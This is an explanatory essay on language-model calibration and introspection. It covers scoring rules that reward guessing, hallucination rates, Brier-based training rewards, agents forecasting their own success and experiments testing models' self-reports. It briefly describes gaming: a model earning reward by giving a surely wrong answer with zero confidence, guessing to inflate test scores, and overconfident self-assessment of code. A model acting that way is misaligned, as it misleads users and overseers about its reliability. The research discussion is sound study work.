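Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that has only learned to predict text tends to be calibrated, in a limited sense. If the texts that the model gives more than a certain probability make up 40% of what it generates but only 30% of its training text, scaling down those probabilities would reduce the training loss. Training should therefore continue until the two shares roughly match.

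The same argument implies that such a model will make mistakes. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that is missing from its training text. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but then it would no longer match its training text.

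A model can be calibrated and still give a wrong answer. With no information about a person's birthday, it might correctly give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it then has to write one date, that date will almost certainly be wrong, and the reader will see it without its probability.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess can never lower the score. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The one that says "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 64 on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they checked used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know".

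They suggest subtracting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If t is the confidence above which a model should answer, the penalty is t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 this is 3, so a model with a chance p of being right expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. The model that guessed its way to 64 would now expect 60 + 4 − 108 = −44, while the other would still score 60.

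Unless the question states the penalty for errors, a model has no basis for choosing how cautious to be. A cautious model does best when the penalty is high, and a bold one does best when it is low. Stating the confidence threshold in the question lets one model do best at every penalty level by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold, which requires an accurate estimate of that chance.

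### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. Its main index gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model got wrong or declined.

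In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models had much lower rates in October, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). So when GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not, while Argon nearly always declines to answer.

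These figures don't measure calibration, because nobody asks the models for a probability. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, and 75% of the answers it gives are right. If it attached a confidence of 75% to each answer, its calibration error would be zero. If it attached 99%, it would be badly overconfident, but its rate would still be 50%. A model that answered every question, got 60% right, and gave each answer a 60% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but have a rate of 100%.

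The rate also doesn't measure how often the answers a model gives are right. A model that got 30 questions right, got 35 wrong and declined 35 would also have a rate of 50%, but fewer than half of its answers would be right. A model can get a very low rate by declining almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the lowest rate as 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B, and the highest accuracy as 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

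The rate is more informative alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had only become more cautious, it would also have declined some questions it could have answered, which would have lowered its accuracy. It is therefore probably better at telling which questions it can answer.

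### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding right answers, which gives the same encouragement to guess as right-or-wrong grading. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on q. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

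p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Chance of being right | Reward for correctness alone | New reward, honest confidence | New reward, claiming certainty |
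|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.60 |

Both parts of the reward are necessary. A model rewarded only for a low Brier loss could give an answer that was certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. The petrol forecaster in an earlier section used the same kind of manipulation, announcing a false probability to make the shortage easier to predict. A model has even more influence over the outcome, because it chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting. Under the new reward, a model that does this gets 0, which is less than p² for any answer with some chance of being right.

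The logarithmic loss would not work in place of the Brier loss because it can be arbitrarily large, even though it also rewards a forecaster for stating her real credence. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a loss of 0.69, or −0.19. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence in it, and earn 0.

Damani and colleagues tried the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

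| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second network that predicts its errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

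The model rewarded only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that was right 63% of the time and assigned 100% confidence to every answer would get the same figures. The new reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The improvement only partly carried over to new tasks. An error of 0.21 is about half the original model's, but it still means that the stated confidence was typically off by about 20 percentage points. Results were similar for models trained on maths problems. Their calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on maths but was still 0.25 on other subjects. The new confidences were also not fully coherent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one question, its confidences in them added up to about 1 on HotpotQA, as they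 should, but often to more than 1 on new tasks.

The trained model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Leaving out this step raised the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding it to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered that model's error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the trained model's improvement in calibration came from its reward.

Two papers from September 2026 attribute some of the remaining trouble to having the model write its confidence as text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training compares several of the model's responses to the same question, so it can learn only from confidences that the model already states. If every response gives 95%, training has no chance to reward 40%, even when 40% would be correct. *Beyond Verbalized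 Confidence* therefore replaces the written percentage with a number that the network computes directly, which training can adjust smoothly towards the right value without needing the model to write a better one first. On maths and coding problems, this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared.

### Agents forecasting their own success

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. To forecast its success, it has to predict both what it will do and whether that will work. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested only the first of these by asking models whether they would refuse a request and then making the request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.017. The error was 0.095 for GPT-5.2 and 0.216 for Llama 3.1 405B,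 which predicted refusal too often. Most of these predictions were easy, because the models nearly always refused a given request or nearly always complied. Sonnet 4.5 was right less than 80% of the time on requests where its behaviour varied.

Models are much worse at forecasting whether their work will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except within the Claude family.

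In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 if the model solved a task and charging $1 if it failed. The model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so they missed out on profit because those probabilities were inaccurate, not because they used them badly. This consistency is also some evidence that the stated probabilities reflect whatever guides the models' decisions.

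*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks. These were 100 software problems that typically required changes to several files. For each problem, a copy of the model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during the work, and after reading the finished code. The copy could inspect the files but not run tests.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
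|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked tasks by their chance of success slightly more accurately before starting than after seeing the resulting code. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code leads models to give less weight to a task's difficulty. One model gave itself a 45% chance because it could not identify the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a neat solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

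A model can appear to become better calibrated as it works through a task without learning anything about whether it will succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast fell from 67% a quarter of the way through to 47% at three-quarters. This brought it closer to the actual success rate of 35% and cut its calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19. But its forecasts fell by about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed, and its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, and it fell slightly more on the tasks the model solved. On an easier set of software tasks, Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Progress through a task did not reliably help models recognise failure in either study.

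Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model's forecasts all fell by about the same amount. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the observed results, reduced the error to 0.01, but the corrected forecasts still barely distinguished good code from bad, like the diagnostic program that gave every patient the base rate. For Claude and Gemini, the forecasts fell more on failed tasks, which suggests that the search for bugs produced some new information, though the evidence is weak with so few tasks.

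Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the success rates are out of date and the size of the gap may be too. Training may also remove the overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state, at each step, the chance that the whole task will succeed. The agent already attempts each task several times during ordinary reinforcement learning, so scoring its forecasts requires no extra attempts. This training made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure in each of the simulated environments tested.

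## Do models' reports about themselves come from their internal states?

As the previous section noted, a model can predict its own mistakes by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without consulting its internal states. Refusals are also easy to predict from outside. The models that Gondil tested mostly predicted their own refusals well, but Gondil did not compare their predictions with another model's. Models refused only 0.3% of the requests that Gondil had labelled borderline, so an outsider who predicted no refusals on these requests would almost always have been right.

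Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, hold that introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a model must report on its own states more reliably than an outsider with the same evidence could. One of their tests uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model that has just written a very strange sentence could infer from the sentence that its temperature was high, but so could any other reader. They therefore compare the model's judgement of its own temperature with the judgement of a different model that sees the same prompt and sentence.

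Researchers test for privileged access in two main ways. One is to check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour does. The other is to change the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text, and check whether the model's reports change to match.

### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. If self-prediction relied only on what such records contain, the first model should have no consistent advantage. But every model they tested predicted itself more accurately than the others predicted it, by a margin that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They also trained GPT-4o and Llama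 70B to predict each other, so that one model's greater ability could not explain the result.

Siyuan Song and colleagues objected, in separate work that Lindsey describes, that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. Since a model resembles itself most, it could predict itself better than other models can without having access to its internal states. Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity would produce. Researchers could settle the matter by comparing a model with others that resemble it more and more closely, such as versions from slightly different training runs, and checking whether any advantage remains that similarity can't explain.

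Even then, the advantage might not come from introspection. A model might predict its answer to a hypothetical question by beginning to answer it, just as a calculator could predict what it would display for 7 × 8 by working out 7 × 8. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, accepts that this would be privileged access, but also requires what it calls second-order computation for introspection. The report must come from an internal state that represents something about another internal state, such as "I guessed that answer".

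Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found a kind of self-knowledge that is harder to explain by evidence available to an outsider, because it concerns random values that nobody could guess from the question alone. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option, and the model could then report these weights without seeing any of its choices. But as Singh and colleagues point out, the model may have stored the weights as facts about itself during training, in which case its reports would not involve monitoring anything as it chooses.

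In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models that had no special training. They asked models to predict things such as the fifth word of their own reply, or the option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Models predicted their own responses better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This is a weaker test than Binder's because the other models had no records of the behaviour of the model they were predicting to learn from.

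When GPT-5.2 had to answer the dilemmas immediately, its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning was closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choice was. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a different model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention over more of the text. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request improved the model's thinking about the dilemma, and the better prediction is not evidence that the model examined itself.

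### Labels taken from activations

In other experiments, models predict facts about their own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong, and sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the activations they produced. They then showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that the model can monitor its activations.

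Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simple classifier that used only the word representations entering the network's first layer. For groups based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, the classifier did at least as well as the model. When they instead defined groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations that matched no difference in meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

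They found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris, for example, but be given a prompt that says it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team used activations to measure how strongly the model held each belief, divided each measure into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the true belief and 42% for the false one. A classifier given only the equivalent of "France" and "Rome" from the prompt was right 57% and 50% of the time.

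In these controls, an outsider with less information did at least as well as the models. The tasks therefore give no reason to think the models used their activations, though they may have. A better test would use labels that depend on the activations and that nobody could work out from the text.

### Inserting a concept

Researchers can meet this condition by changing the activations without changing the text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. This gave a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents bread inside that model. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might insert thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations.

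A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before it mentioned the concept. The last requirement excludes trials in which the model detects the thought by noticing its own odd choice of words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey inserted nothing, none of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials.

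Lindsey considers the detection more interesting than the naming. A vector for bread would be expected to make a model say "bread", but it has no obvious connection with the idea that someone has inserted a thought. Lindsey tested whether any disturbance makes a model more likely to say yes by inserting the same vectors before unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether the model says yes because that lets it talk about the inserted concept. When told that it could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

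But the ability is unreliable. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation about inserted thoughts and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey made the model's reply to an unrelated sentence begin with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the vector for bread while the model was reading the earlier sentence, it more often claimed the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Inserting the vector after the word had no such effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against its earlier activations, which someone reading the conversation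 could not do.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the insertion experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They counted detection and naming separately and left out incoherent replies.

| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of correct naming | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
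| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Both models often detected an insertion but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the inserted concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot directly identify what it is. On their view, a model names the right concept only because the inserted vector keeps making that word a more likely output.

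Three further experiments with Qwen support this explanation. When the researchers ended the insertion before the model began its reply, the model detected insertions about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the insertion was at later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came later, after about 43 words on average at one layer. Placing the concept word in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply improved naming more than detection at every layer.

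Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that models may recognise concepts inserted into their internal states. They stopped the insertion early, and the model still contained information that could pick out the right concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information may persist without the model recognising it. Experimenters could test this by comparing how often the same leftover information leads a model to name the concept when asked about inserted thoughts and when asked an unrelated question. If the model named it much more often when asked about inserted thoughts, a push towards the word would not be enough to explain the naming.

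Lederman and Mahowald's controls are less favourable to detection than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an inserted thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on settings where Qwen said yes more often about itself than about another model. Even at one of these settings, insertions led Qwen to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes explains part of the effect but probably not all of it.

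### How detection works inside one model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection through the layers of Gemma 3 27B, using a tool that breaks the network's activity into features, recurring patterns that each tend to respond to a particular kind of input. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, are active by default and make the model more likely to answer no. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in different directions. Each weakens the gates slightly, and if the gates become weak enough, the model answers yes.

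Changing the gates' activity changed the model's answers. Gemma normally detected about 39.5% of insertions, but only 10.1% when the researchers reset the most important gates to their usual activity. When they made the model name a concept anyway, the same reset lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection and naming thus depend on largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald had inferred from behaviour. When the researchers copied the gates' weakened state into runs with no insertion, the model reported an inserted thought up to 25% of the time.

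Detection also depends on more than a single direction in the activations that represents "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and inserted the difference between their vectors, once as it was and once with its sign reversed. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of these opposite insertions could trigger it, but both did in 23% of pairs.

Detection depends heavily on the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The table compares versions of Gemma at a lower insertion strength. "Refusal removed" means the researchers suppressed a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests.

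| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought after an insertion | Reports a thought with no insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict text | About 40% | 42% |
| Released version | 11% | 0% |
| Released version, refusal removed | 64% | 7% |

The first version of Gemma says yes equally often with or without an insertion, so its answers don't detect insertions. In another family of models, OLMo, Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect insertions appeared when the models learned to prefer the better of two replies. The released Gemma seems able to detect more than it reports, perhaps because it learned in training to deny having thoughts. Adding one learned vector to its activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms.

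### Is it only an alarm?

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model's answers can't show which one it detects. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". In these trials, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to that concept, but the experimenters don't change its activations.

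Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were an inserted thought or nothing. But they often reported an inserted thought on gaslight trials too. This result alone is weak evidence against the models, because neither choice described what had happened on those trials. Singh and colleagues then offered a third choice, a manipulation through the text. Llama was close to chance and chose the inserted thought too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed with three choices. They could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

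They conclude that these models' answers are consistent with a general detector of irregularities. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would often report insertions correctly, but few people would call this introspection. The gates in Gemma could be a more elaborate detector of this kind.

Singh and colleagues do not treat their three-way test as decisive either. A system might accurately represent its own states but not whether the text or an experimenter caused them, and a simple alarm might learn to detect the typical signs of each cause. They think an answer would require both an experiment in which an alarm and a genuine representation of the model's own state would lead to different reports, and evidence from inside the network that a separate process produces the reports. They regard the work on Gemma as a first step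 towards that internal evidence.

### Finding the altered sentence

A tendency to say yes doesn't help a model answer where a change occurred. Ely Hahami and colleagues therefore altered Llama 3.1 8B's activations on one sentence in a list and asked the model which sentence it was. It was right 88% of the time. In 2026 Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues switched off units at random or added random noise instead of using concepts. Random noise doesn't correspond to any word, so a push towards saying a particular word can't explain success. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) report in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that Fornasiere's team found OLMo models learn to locate these disturbances while they are still training only to predict text.

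Rubin and colleagues tested how hard this task is. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations on one of them, and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. A random guess would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
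| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a classifier could read the location of the change from the model's activations almost perfectly, but the model learned to report it only later. Even before the model had any training, the classifier was right 37% of the time, because changing one sentence affects the activations for later words regardless of what the network has learned.

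These figures come from a disturbance at the first layer four times the size of a typical activation, a setting Rubin and colleagues chose after trying many others. When the disturbance was equally strong but at a later layer, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, against 83.1% for the classifier. The model's score may therefore depend on where the researchers made the change, and a high score may mean only that the answer was easy to read. They also have no evidence that the model uses the same traces as the classifier. Testing this would require altering those traces and seeing whether the model's answer moves to another sentence. The ability to find an altered sentence would still be weak evidence of whether a model can report a belief or a doubt.

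### Reports of confidence

Confidence differs from an inserted thought because models presumably estimate it in ordinary use, but the estimate may not come from the process that produces the answer. In a case study that Lindsey cites, the mechanism a model uses to detect whether it has information about a person or thing appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve that information. A model could then recognise a scientist's name and treat her birthday as known, but fail to retrieve it. Similarly, psychologists have found that people sometimes judge whether they will remember something by how familiar it seems.

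There is good evidence that models use an internal confidence signal to make decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, then saw them again and could decline to answer. Its confidence the first time predicted whether it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty. The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. So GPT-4o was not simply declining the questions it usually gets wrong. In all four models tested, adding a model's stated confidence to its output probabilities also improved predictions of which questions it declined.

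The same paper altered the signal in Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activations towards low confidence made the model decline 66.5% of questions, and pushing them towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. However, the experiment measured the model's decisions to decline rather than its reports about itself. Part of the effect may also be a direct push towards or away from declining, because the paper found the direction to push in by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions where it did not.

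Kumaran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about self-reports. They found the state described earlier, which occurs in Gemma just after its answer and affects the confidence it later states. Copying this state from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, and copying in the other direction raised it. These changes were larger than those from copying between questions with similar confidence. A mechanism that only detected unusual activations would not produce this pattern, because it would respond to copying in both directions but nothing would make the rating rise in one and fall in the other.

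To trace how the signal reaches the report, the researchers blocked the model's access to the question and answer while it wrote its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking access to the position just after the answer changed about 21%. The rating therefore relies partly on an assessment the model has already made. The stored state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%, so this assessment reflects more than the answer's probability. The stored state also affected stated confidence in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small.

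So at least some models do read an internal confidence signal and report it, but it is less clear that the signal is about the model itself. In these experiments, Gemma's earlier answer was part of the prompt, and Kumaran and colleagues point out that this produces exactly the same state as when the model writes the answer itself. The state would also be the same if someone else had written those words in the same place. The signal may assess how well an answer fits a question, as a teacher assesses a pupil's work, and the model then reports that assessment as its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in a stronger sense.

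The signal would show privileged access only if it predicted the model's mistakes better than an equally capable outsider who had seen the same questions and answers and studied the model's record. Kadavath and colleagues came close to this comparison. They found that each of two similar models predicted its own successes slightly better than it predicted the other's, but they did not trace these predictions to an internal state. Kumaran and colleagues did trace the internal state, but they did not compare the model with an outsider.
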